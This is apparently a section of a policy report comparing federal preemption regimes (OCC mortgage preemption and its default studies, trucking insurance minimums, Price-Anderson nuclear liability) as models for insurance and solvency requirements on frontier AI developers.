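A US bank can get its charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury Department that charters and supervises national banks. Before 2004, national banks also had to obey many laws of the states where they lent. Independent mortgage companies, which make home loans but take no deposits, had little federal oversight and were regulated mainly by the states.

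Congress restricted abusive mortgages in 1994, but only those with very high rates or fees. These made up about 1% of subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit, according to Di Maggio and Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2016). North Carolina passed a stronger law in 1999, and 20 states and the District of Columbia had one by January 2007. These laws restricted loans made without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. They also restricted features such as prepayment penalties, charges for paying off a loan early that can trap a borrower in an expensive mortgage.

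The laws also affected lenders through the investors who bought their loans. Moody's, a credit rating agency, announced that it would count the likely cost of state-law violations when it rated bundles of mortgages. Lenders that might have broken a state law then had to offer investors extra protection against losses, which made risky loans more expensive to sell.

### The 2004 rule and *Watters*

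In August 2003 the OCC decided that Georgia's law did not apply to National City Bank or its subsidiaries, one of which was a large subprime lender. Its general rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), took effect that February and freed national banks from state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" their lending powers, including licensing requirements and limits on loan terms. State laws on contracts, injuries, crime and zoning still applied if they affected lending only incidentally.

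The OCC argued that banks now lent nationwide and needed one set of standards. Six banks had estimated the start-up cost of complying with a single California law on credit card warnings at about $44 million. The OCC added that after Georgia passed its mortgage law, investors stopped buying certain Georgia mortgages and many lenders stopped making them. It also said its own standards gave customers strong protection. State officials replied that the OCC had no authority to issue the rule, and consumer groups considered its standards too weak.

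According to the Congressional Research Service, the OCC issued a second rule the same day that claimed exclusive power to oversee national banks except where federal law provided otherwise. The Supreme Court supported much of the OCC's position in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank* (2007). Wachovia Mortgage had given up its Michigan registration after it became a subsidiary of a national bank, and the state's regulator, Linda Watters, told the company it could no longer lend there. The Court held, 5–3, that a national bank's mortgage subsidiary was subject to OCC supervision, not state licensing and inspection. The dissenters objected that the subsidiary was an ordinary state corporation and that Congress had never exempted such companies.

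To qualify for the exemption, a lender needed only a connection to a national charter, which it could acquire. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) report in *The Preemption Effect* that JP Morgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and that national banks expanded in subprime lending partly by buying independent mortgage companies. In states with strong lending laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Exempt lenders here include federal savings institutions, which a different regulator had exempted in 1996.

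### What federal examiners checked

The OCC required national banks to hold minimum capital, examined them regularly and collected their financial reports. It could order banks to change their practices and punish those that did not. This was much closer supervision than any AI developer faces under the state frontier laws.

However, bank capital mainly protects depositors and the federal fund that insures them. A bank could pass every capital test while making loans that ruined its borrowers, especially if it sold the loans. For example, a bank might lend $200,000, collect $6,000 in fees and sell the mortgage to investors a month later. If the borrower defaulted after two years, they would lose the house and the investors would lose money, but the bank's capital would usually be unaffected.

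The OCC's 2004 rule did bar national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what the home would fetch in foreclosure, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay, and from engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. But the OCC acknowledged that it had no authority to write rules defining particular practices as unfair, such as "flipping" (repeatedly refinancing a borrower to collect new fees). It could only act against individual banks afterward.

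Ding and his co-authors describe the federal approach to borrowers' ability to repay as a mix of non-binding guidelines, examinations, orders and sanctions, which was less strict than the strong state laws and harder for outsiders to see. Anyone arguing that one federal examiner is enough for AI would need to show that the examiner checks for the harms covered by the state rules it replaces.

### Defaults before and after the rule

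Ding and colleagues studied 1.07 million subprime and other nonprime mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They used federal lending records to identify each lender's regulator. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and 23% of the loans met that definition.

A simple comparison of loans made before and after the rule would have been misleading, because lending standards were falling everywhere. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

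1. For each period, they compared the odds of default on national banks' loans in states with strong laws and in states without them. They adjusted for differences in credit scores, home equity, local house prices and unemployment.
2. They measured how much this ratio rose after the rule.
3. They divided the result by the equivalent change for independent mortgage companies in the strong-law states, which still had to obey state law.

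Before the rule, national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans had 35% lower odds of default in strong-law states than elsewhere. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the odds were only 21% lower. The ratio of the odds in strong-law states to the odds elsewhere had risen by a factor of 1.20, while the equivalent ratio for independent companies had barely changed. The exemption's estimated effect is therefore a 20% increase in the odds of default.

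The results for other loans were different. A number above 1 means that exempt banks' loans deteriorated more than those of independent companies.

| Type of loan | Loans in the sample | Effect on 2004 loans | Effect on 2005–06 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 185,793 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 333,320 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-rate home purchase | 139,128 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
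| Adjustable-rate home purchase | 409,230 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Only fixed-rate refinancing, 17% of the sample, showed a clear harmful effect. In the largest group, adjustable-rate purchase loans, independent companies' lending deteriorated considerably more than the exempt national banks' lending. The researchers point out that state laws mostly restricted refinancing, so independent companies were also free to make riskier purchase loans. This could explain a lack of effect on purchase loans, but not why the national banks did so much better.

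The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), also finds a larger increase in default risk among exempt loans. It describes the result as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report found almost no effect. Both versions find that the exemption raised default risk, but they differ on which loans it affected most, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The article calls its findings "initial evidence."

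The sample also left out loans that lenders kept and loans that had been paid off or foreclosed on before December 2006. A program on state attorneys general at Columbia Law School funded the 2010 study, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). State attorneys general had opposed the OCC's rule, but the study's tables include unfavorable results, which suggests that the researchers did not hide evidence against their case.

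### Effects on credit, house prices and competitors

Di Maggio and Kermani compared counties instead of individual loans. If the rule mattered, lending should have grown most where national banks already had a large market share and state law had been strict. Within states with strict laws, they measured the difference in lending growth between counties with large and small national bank shares, then subtracted the same difference in states without such laws.

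The rule increased annual lending by about 11% between 2004 and 2006. An increase of roughly that size raised annual growth in house prices by about 3.3 percentage points. Lending and house prices later fell more sharply in the affected counties than elsewhere. The extra lending accounts for an estimated 20–30% of the rise in house prices.

The timing of defaults matters when judging any exemption. Where national banks had the largest share of lending, the rule reduced delinquencies by about 30% during the boom and increased them by a similar amount in the recession. Easy credit let struggling households refinance or borrow more instead of missing payments, so a regulator who checked default rates in 2005 would have concluded that the exemption was working well.

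*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) finds that exempt banks made more loans with prepayment penalties. In counties where those banks had a large market share, lenders still under state law responded by offering risky features that the law did not restrict, such as deferred repayment of the principal, and by attracting borrowers with low introductory rates. An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), estimated that the direct effect of the exemption on national banks explained about 10% of the growth in the riskier loan terms.

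This is a problem for the study of loan defaults, which used independent companies to measure what would have happened without the exemption. If the exemption pushed those companies into riskier lending too, the comparison understates the harm. That might explain part of the surprising result for purchase loans, although independent companies also had other reasons to take risks while investors were eager to buy mortgages.

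### Lenders under state supervision did worse

Defenders of the OCC can point out that much of the worst lending came from firms that the rule did not exempt. Independent mortgage companies made 60% of the loans in the 2010 sample. Among adjustable-rate purchase loans made in strong-law states in 2005 and 2006, 37% of the independent companies' loans defaulted, compared with 21% of the national banks' loans. State laws applied to the independent companies throughout and did not prevent their high default rate.

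Federal examiners may also have been stricter than state ones. Di Maggio and Kermani cite research by Agarwal and others that found federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. But that research compared federal and state examiners who took turns examining state-chartered banks. It did not cover the OCC, and the ratings measured a bank's soundness rather than its treatment of borrowers.

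The default rates for fixed-rate refinancing, before any adjustment for borrowers' circumstances, allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of oversight.

| Lender and state | Loans made 2002–03 | Loans made 2005–06 |
|---|---|---|
| National banks, strong state law | 2.8% | 8.7% (now exempt) |
| National banks, no strong state law | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Independent companies, strong state law | 8.7% | 14.4% |
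| Independent companies, no strong state law | 13.6% | 17.3% |

Default rates were lowest when lenders faced both federal examiners and a strong state law. With only one of the two, the rates were nearly the same, at 8.2% and 8.7%. Differences among borrowers explain part of the gap, and adjusting for them reduces the national banks' advantage in strong-law states to the 35% reported above. Even so, this is the best evidence in any of these cases on whether one federal supervisor can replace the states, and it suggests that federal supervision and state law served different functions.

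The other objection is that state laws reduced credit. Several studies that Di Maggio and Kermani reviewed found fewer subprime loans where the laws were strict, and the OCC's account of Georgia suggests the same. Some families who could have repaid a loan were probably refused one. Others avoided a loan that would have cost them their home, and the higher delinquencies after 2007 suggest that this group was substantial. No study discussed here compared the two groups. The default studies also did not count borrowers who kept their homes but lost much of their savings to high fees.

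### The Dodd-Frank Act

Congress narrowed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. Under Section 1044, the National Bank Act preempts a state consumer finance law if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a national bank's powers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging U.S. Supreme Court to settle circuit split* (2026). That test comes from a 1996 Supreme Court case and is harder for a bank to meet than "obstruct, impair, or condition." The OCC must also examine state laws case by case, and courts give its conclusions only as much weight as its reasoning deserves.

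Congress ended the exemption for subsidiaries, which reversed *Watters*, but kept a limited exemption for national banks themselves. It also filled gaps in the federal rules by setting minimum standards for every lender. All mortgage lenders must now make a reasonable effort to determine whether a borrower can repay, and a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, can define unfair practices by rule. States may give consumers more protection than the bureau does. Congress made these changes about three years after the subprime lending boom ended.

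### *Cantero* and the new OCC rules

The new test left courts to decide how much interference is significant. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on mortgage escrow accounts, which hold borrowers' money for property taxes and insurance. A borrower with an average balance of $4,000 would earn at least $80 a year. Bank of America refused to pay, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favor, holding that any state control over a federal banking power was enough for preemption.

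In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court rejected that approach. It did not decide whether federal law preempted New York's law. It told lower courts to make a practical comparison between the state law and those in its earlier banking cases, based on the nature and degree of each law's interference with national banks' powers.

Courts applying this test have disagreed. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, again sided with the bank in *Cantero v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026). The majority emphasized banks' loss of discretion over interest and the difficulty of following different state rules, according to National Law Review's *Cantero II*. Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, arguing that her colleagues had returned to the approach the Supreme Court rejected. Other appeals courts upheld similar laws in Rhode Island and California.

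On May 15, 2026, ten days after the New York decision, the OCC declared that federal law preempts New York's requirement and 13 equivalent state laws, and issued a rule leaving escrow interest to each bank's business judgment. It has also issued an interim rule and order on bank fees (KPMG, 2026). Critics say the agency is reviving the approach that Congress curtailed after the crisis (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court*). Ten states sued in August to block the escrow rules (Finkelstein, 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*).

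On October 5 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the New York, Rhode Island and California cases, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Takes Next Step Toward Resolving National Bank Act Preemption Split* (2026). The request did not commit the Court to hearing any of them. Sixteen years after Congress rewrote the test, whether a national bank must pay a borrower $80 a year still depends on which appeals court covers the state and how much weight judges give the OCC.

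## Trucking and nuclear power: who decides how much insurance a firm must hold

Congress freed self-funded health plans from state solvency rules without making employers show that they could pay claims. It also displaced much of the states' regulation of trucking and nuclear power, but it required firms in both industries to prove that they could pay for accidents. States can require trucking firms to carry more insurance than the federal minimum, while federal law sets the amount for nuclear power.

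### State powers over trucking

The federal government began regulating trucking in 1935 and controlled rates and services for decades. Congress loosened those controls in 1980. Because state rules still held back competition, Congress banned state rules on truckers' prices, routes and services in 1994. A year later, it extended the ban to brokers, the firms that match freight with trucks.

The same section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* preserves states' authority to regulate motor vehicle safety and to control routes based on a truck's size, weight or hazardous cargo. It also preserves their authority over "minimum amounts of financial responsibility relating to insurance requirements and self-insurance authorization." Congress therefore treated insurance, like safety, as part of protecting the public.

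The limits of the safety exception were in dispute until *Montgomery*, the 2026 case about the broker that hired a poorly rated trucking company. With the federal government's support, the broker, C.H. Robinson, argued that an exception broad enough to cover its hiring decisions would cancel the whole ban. The Supreme Court disagreed, because many state rules on prices and routes have nothing to do with safety, so the ban would still block them. It read "with respect to motor vehicles" to mean "concerning" them, and a broker's choice of trucking company concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

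The decision left an odd gap for trips within a single state. A separate clause bars states from regulating brokers' services on those trips, and it has no safety exception. Justice Kavanaugh noted that everyone in the case agreed the clause blocks lawsuits over them. If a truck hits a car in Illinois, the car's driver might be able to sue the broker if the load came from Indiana, but not if it was going from Chicago to somewhere else in Illinois.

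Kavanaugh also pointed out that federal law requires trucking companies, but not brokers, to carry insurance for crashes. He took this as some evidence that Congress had not expected people to sue brokers. He gave more weight to the lack of federal safety rules for brokers' hiring, since barring the lawsuits would have left brokers in a "black hole" with no meaningful safety regulation. Brokers must post $75,000 in security, but this money is meant to cover unpaid freight charges, according to a report to Congress by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA, 2026). An injured person can now win a judgment against a small broker that cannot pay it.

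### A federal minimum frozen since 1985

A company that hauls other people's freight across state lines must have at least $750,000 in liability insurance. About 456,000 such companies must file proof with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Companies that carry only their own goods in their own trucks have no federal minimum unless the goods are hazardous, according to NEFI's *FMCSA Report Asserts Financial Responsibility Standards Are Inadequate* (2026), a notice from a fuel dealers' trade group.

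Congress chose the $750,000 figure in 1980. The current minimums took effect in 1985 and have not changed since, although medical costs have risen much faster than other prices.

| Carrier | Minimum since 1985 | Equivalent in 2024, general prices | Equivalent in 2024, medical prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| General freight | $750,000 | $2.2 million | $3.7 million |
| Oil and some hazardous materials | $1 million | $2.9 million | $5.0 million |
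| Other hazardous materials | $5 million | $14.6 million | $24.8 million |
| Small buses (up to 15 seats) | $1.5 million | $4.4 million | $7.5 million |
| Large buses | $5 million | $14.6 million | $24.8 million |

The gap is wider if the calculation starts in 1980. According to an amendment filed with the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), $750,000 in 1980 was equivalent to $5.8 million in 2025 after adjusting for medical inflation.

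Whether the minimum is too low depends on whether one counts crashes or their cost. A study that FMCSA funded in 2013 estimated that fewer than 1% of crashes involving commercial vehicles cost more than the minimum. But the Trucking Alliance, a coalition of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, examined 8,692 settlements that its members paid between 2005 and 2011. If every company had carried only the $750,000 minimum, insurance would not have covered 42% of the total cost. Most companies buy somewhat more than they must. The American Trucking Associations found that 83% of heavy-truck policies were for $1 million.

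In 2014, FMCSA began considering a higher minimum and received almost 2,200 comments. It gave up in 2017 because it lacked data on what higher cover would cost and how often claims exceeded the limits. Its 2026 report describes much the same problem, since companies settle many lawsuits confidentially and insurers treat their claims data as proprietary. FMCSA says it would need anonymized records of individual claims to judge whether the minimum is high enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026) suggests that Congress might consider whether insurers could report such data. A regulator setting a minimum for AI developers would face the same obstacle if the developers settled injury claims privately and no law made them disclose the amounts.

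Congress hasn't raised the figure either. In 2021 the House voted 221 to 201 for a highway bill with a $2 million minimum (FreightWaves, *House Democrats succeed in boosting trucking insurance to $2 million*), but the increase did not become law. A pending House bill, H.R. 8218, would set the minimum at $5 million and allow adjustments for medical inflation every five years. Truckers object that premiums are already rising and that some insurers have withdrawn from the market. They blame investors who fund other people's lawsuits for a share of the winnings.

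States can act in the meantime, and New Jersey has doubled the minimum to $1.5 million. The New Jersey Department of Banking and Insurance says the increase doesn't apply to trucks registered in other states. If a New Jersey truck on a local delivery causes a crash in Newark with $1.4 million in damages, its insurance should cover the whole amount. If a Pennsylvania truck causes the same crash, its insurer might owe only $750,000, and the victim would have to collect the other $650,000 from the trucking company, which might not have it.

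### How a trucking company can insure itself

A trucking company can apply to FMCSA for permission to self-insure. The eCFR's *Qualifications as a self-insurer and other securities or agreements*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets out what an applicant should show:

- **Net worth:** enough tangible assets, relative to the size of its operations, to pay everyone it injures. The rule sets no fixed ratio and leaves the judgment to FMCSA.
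- **A funding program:** an arrangement that protects the public as well as the minimum insurance would, such as a trust fund, reserves, a bank's letter of credit, a parent company's guarantee or insurance for very large claims.
- **Safety:** a current "satisfactory" federal safety rating, if the company has been rated.

FMCSA must refuse to let a company self-insure if its safety rating is below satisfactory. If a self-insured company loses its satisfactory rating, its permission expires automatically 30 days later, and it must buy insurance to keep operating. The trucking company in *Montgomery* allegedly had a "conditional" rating, which would have barred it from self-insuring however much money it had.

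This test is better than any in the AI proposals that would exempt developers, because it covers both wealth and conduct, and a company loses the privilege when its conduct gets worse. The public can also ask to see a company's proof of coverage, including a self-insurance authorization, under a related federal regulation.

The test still has two weaknesses. A company that federal inspectors have never rated only has to certify that it is unrated, so it can qualify without a safety record. The funding program also has to match only the minimum insurance, so the financial test gets a little easier to pass each year the minimum stays at $750,000.

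A company's wealth can also disappear before victims collect. Yellow, a large trucking company, went bankrupt in 2023 after receiving a $700 million federal loan during the first Trump administration. *Yellow Corp. Gets Nod On New Procedures For Injury Claims* (Wittenberg, 2024) reports that a judge approved procedures under which Yellow's insurance policies would apply to only certain injury claims. People whose claims fall outside a bankrupt company's policies usually have to compete with its other creditors. Everyone injured by a bankrupt self-insured company would be in that position for any amount not covered by a trust fund or guarantee.

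### The Price-Anderson layers

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. It limits what plant owners can owe the public after an accident and requires them to arrange in advance to pay up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, gives the details in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

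Each nuclear site must have $500 million in private liability insurance, which it buys from a single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers. A site with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1 million for it in 2025, or 0.2% of the coverage. According to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, the limit applies over the life of the policy, so payments for one accident reduce what remains for the next.

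If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this layer "a nuclear industry self-insurance system." The share for each of the 95 reactors in the pool is capped at about $158 million. If damages are likely to exceed both layers, a court can approve a surcharge of up to 5%, about $7.9 million per reactor. Congress has committed to consider further relief after that, but it has not promised any amount.

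Consider an accident that causes $20 billion in damage to the public.

| Source of money | Most it can provide | Paid in this accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | $500 million |
| Charge on every reactor | $15.01 billion | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge on every reactor | $0.75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Congress, if it chooses | No set amount | Up to $3.74 billion |

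A company that owned 20 reactors would owe about $3.3 billion, even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. This gives every owner a more direct reason to care about the others' safety than ordinary insurance would. In a smaller accident with $3 billion in damage, each reactor's share would be about $26 million.

Reactor owners pay the charges in annual installments, according to the American Nuclear Society. An older NRC document gives a limit of about $19 million per reactor per year when the maximum charge was about $121 million, so paying in full would have taken seven years. Once payments exceed 15% of the funds, or roughly $2.3 billion, a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims.

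The second layer therefore depends on owners staying solvent for years after an accident that could also damage their business. In 2004, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance requirements for plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies are not normally responsible for their debts. The pool also shrinks by about $158 million whenever a reactor leaves it.

The largest test so far, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, did not reach the second layer. During the accident, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and they later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, around half of the $140 million then available. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. After the accident, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to clean up their own sites, so it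 began requiring separate cleanup insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

Unlike the trucking minimum, these amounts have risen. The maximum charge was $95.8 million per reactor in 2004, and the law now requires an inflation adjustment every five years. Private insurance rose from $300 million per site in 2004 to $450 million, and then to $500 million in January 2024.

The limit on liability is also a subsidy to owners, because victims of a very large accident, or taxpayers, bear the risk of damage beyond the limit.

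### *PG&E* and the economic reasons for a state ban

The Price-Anderson Act deals with compensation. Radiation safety is a separate federal field, and in two cases from the 1980s the Supreme Court considered how much authority that leaves to the states.

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban.

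The Court reasoned that Congress had left the federal government to decide whether a plant is safe to build and run, and states to decide whether they need the power and whether it is worth the cost. A ban based on fear of radiation would have been preempted. California argued instead that plants might have to shut down if they ran out of room for their waste, which would make electricity expensive and unreliable. The Court accepted that explanation and refused to investigate what individual legislators had really wanted, adding that this would be pointless because a state could refuse new plants on economic grounds anyway.

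The utilities also argued that the ban obstructed Congress's goal of promoting nuclear power. The Court answered that Congress did not intend to promote nuclear power "at all costs." Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have gone further and let a state refuse nuclear plants even for safety reasons.

A state could rely on the same distinction to defend an insurance requirement for AI. If federal law displaced only state rules on model safety, the state could argue that its requirement is meant to make sure that victims get paid. But the distinction helps most when Congress has not defined which subjects federal law displaces. If an express preemption clause plainly covered the requirement, the state's economic motive would not save it.

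### *Silkwood* and punitive damages

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma that made plutonium fuel. Tests over three days in November 1974 found plutonium on her body, and later in her apartment. She died in a car crash a few days afterward. Her father sued the company, and a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

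A federal appeals court threw out the punitive award, reasoning that punishing a plant for unsafe operation amounts to regulating its safety. The Supreme Court reversed 5 to 4 in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984). The majority relied heavily on Price-Anderson because Congress had designed the act on the assumption that victims would sue under state law. The majority admitted that it was awkward to bar states from regulating nuclear safety while letting their juries punish unsafe plants, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate this.

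Justice Powell's dissent argued that a $10 million penalty lets a jury without technical expertise set safety standards for a plant that federal experts already supervise. Justice Blackmun also dissented, but he distinguished compensatory from punitive damages. Federal regulators don't compensate people for their injuries, but punitive damages serve the same purpose as a federal fine. His distinction is reasonable for anyone who wants federal regulators to have the final say on safety and victims to be compensated.

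The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower court could consider Kerr-McGee's remaining objections to the $10 million award. The company settled in 1986 for $1.38 million.

Later changes also narrowed the ruling. In 1988 Congress barred punitive damages in nuclear accident cases where the federal government would have to reimburse the company. Several federal appeals courts have since held that federal radiation limits define how careful a plant must be. People harmed by radiation can still sue, but a plant that stayed within the limits has a strong defense to a negligence claim. A developer could ask a court to treat a federal AI safety standard the same way, so if Congress wanted juries to judge developers independently of that standard, it would have to say so in the statute.

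### Limits of the two models for AI

These statutes show that Congress can displace state rules and still protect people who are owed money. The trucking statute does this most simply, and copying one clause from it would remove any doubt about state insurance rules under the FRONTIER Act. The clause would not make states set insurance requirements, though, and New Jersey's increase shows that one state's rule may protect its residents from only some of the firms that can harm them.

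The nuclear system gives victims access to much more money, but it relies on 95 similar reactors to share the cost. The proposals to copy Price-Anderson for AI would start with only a handful of developers, whose models and risks differ more than reactors do.

Neither system offers a reliable way to decide how much insurance to require for a disaster that has never happened. Hundreds of thousands of truck crashes a year give insurers enough experience to price the risk, even if they don't share the data. In 1957 Congress had no such record for reactors. It required $60 million in private insurance, about the most that insurers would sell, and added $500 million in government coverage. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, more than 12 times the combined coverage.

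## Insurance and solvency rules for frontier AI developers

Trucking companies and reactor owners must show that they could pay for an accident, but frontier AI developers have no such duty. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly require disclosure, which can help victims in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a developer's published safety commitments strengthen the case that those commitments represent reasonable care. But a victim who wins can collect only what the developer is able to pay.

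### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. This weakens its reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. If a firm has assets A and a probability p of causing harm H, its expected loss is p times the smaller of H and A.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $30 billion in harm. The expected harm is $300 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only $50 million. A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $150 million in expected harm. It would save the developer only $25 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not pay for it.

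Suppose the law requires the developer to buy $20 billion in insurance, which pays victims before the developer does. An insurer that charged exactly what it expected to pay out would set the premium at $200 million a year, or $100 million if the developer adopted the safety measure.

| | No insurance | Premium reflects safety | Premium ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that victims could collect | $5 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
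| Developer's expected yearly cost without the measure | $50 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| Expected yearly cost with the measure, before paying for it | $25 million | $125 million | $225 million |
| Saving from the measure | $25 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| Worth spending $100 million? | No | Yes | No |

Victims would collect far more in both insured cases. But the developer would become safer only if the insurer could tell that the measure worked and lowered the premium in return. Insurance could also make smaller accidents more likely, because an insured developer would pay nothing beyond its premium for a $4 billion accident that an uninsured one would have to cover itself. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers try to limit it with deductibles, inspections and conditions on coverage.

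Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, was surprised to conclude that the AI industry's main problem is not judgment-proofness, the inability to pay damages in full. The simple model of judgment-proofness ignores future profits and everything else that owners value. Trout doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. In Trout's view, the race for market share and the overconfidence of start-up founders distort decisions at least as much as judgment-proofness does. This is a plausible account of why developers take risks, but the victims of a bankrupt developer could still go uncompensated.

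### What current law and pending bills require

None of the three state frontier AI laws requires developers to hold insurance, capital or a bond, and Congress has passed no general AI law that could impose such a requirement. H.R. 9925, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not add one. It would require large developers to disclose who owns them, but not how much money they have.

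Illinois's SB 3444, the federal RISE Act and the first version of California's SB 813 offered developers immunity without requiring proof that they could pay damages. Ohio's House Bill 628 is similar, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). If a state-licensed organization had verified an AI system, courts would presume that nobody was liable for the kinds of harm the organization had checked for. Victims could rebut this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier, or a risk concealed after verification. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

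Calls for compulsory insurance have come mainly from researchers. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for example, wants governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must.

### What the leading developers could pay

Trout tested whether each developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The figures come from mid-2025 or earlier.

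| Developer | Revenue | Valuation or assets | Trout's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year each | Net assets of hundreds of billions each | Very likely able to pay |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024; $13 billion projected for 2025 | Valued at $300 billion | Uncertain; would need to raise money |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion a year | Valued at about $60 billion | Possibly insolvent, but the start-up most able to raise money |
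| xAI | About $100 million a year | Valued at $80 billion | Better placed than other start-ups |
| Mistral | About $30 million a year | Valued at about $6 billion | Plausibly insolvent |

Revenue in this industry can triple in a year, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which developers are solvent now. No state frontier AI law gives officials access to a private developer's accounts, and Trout had to rely largely on press reports.

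Trout's favorable view of xAI depends partly on Musk's personal fortune, but shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. Musk could choose to rescue xAI, but victims usually could not force him to. xAI also had a supercomputer with 200,000 Nvidia chips, which would add about $4 billion to its assets if it owned them.

A high valuation is also an unreliable source of compensation. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of as much as $14 billion in 2026. To pay a large judgment, it would have to sell shares just after a disaster had given investors a reason to leave. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are mostly algorithms, brands and skilled employees. These assets are hard to sell in bankruptcy, and employees can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete agreements.

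The developers have little insurance against losses on this scale. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and is using its own funds. CSIS says Anthropic was reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

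Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive does not by itself make a group of companies richer. If a developer with $5 billion moved $1 billion into a captive, the group would still have $5 billion in total. Victims would benefit only if a regulator stopped the parent from taking the money back or if the captive bought more cover from outside insurers.

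Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $200,000 and lost $10 million because of a faulty answer could recover at most $200,000, unless an exception applied, such as the one for intellectual property claims. These terms do not bind a third party injured by the same model, but they can leave the customer as the only party with unlimited, uninsured liability.

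### Why size does not show ability to pay

Federal law lets wealthy trucking companies insure themselves. If a legislature wanted to give the largest AI developers a similar exemption from an insurance duty, the existing thresholds would be a poor way to choose them. In 2024 OpenAI's revenue was seven times the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and the company still lost billions of dollars.

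The federal thresholds could favor the poorer of two companies. Suppose two developers each earn $6 billion in revenue over three years and raise $15 billion from investors. One spends $20 billion on AI development and has at most $1 billion left. The other spends $8 billion and could have up to $13 billion left. H.R. 9925 would classify the first as "very large" and put the second in a lower tier. Spending is a sign of powerful models, so this classification makes sense for safety duties, but it is the wrong way to decide who can do without insurance.

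A sounder test would subtract a developer's debts and pending claims from its cash and other easily sold assets, then compare the result with a specified loss, such as $5 billion. The developer would be tested every quarter and would have to buy insurance soon after failing. The trucking rule has some of these features, but it also relies on federal safety ratings. AI developers have no equivalent rating, so a legislature would have to use audits or incident records instead.

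### Insurers' withdrawal from AI risks

A compulsory insurance law would work only if developers could buy the insurance, and many insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. CSIS found that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies. The Information reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests. Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would bar coverage for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could end a company's coverage by mentioning AI in the complaint. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

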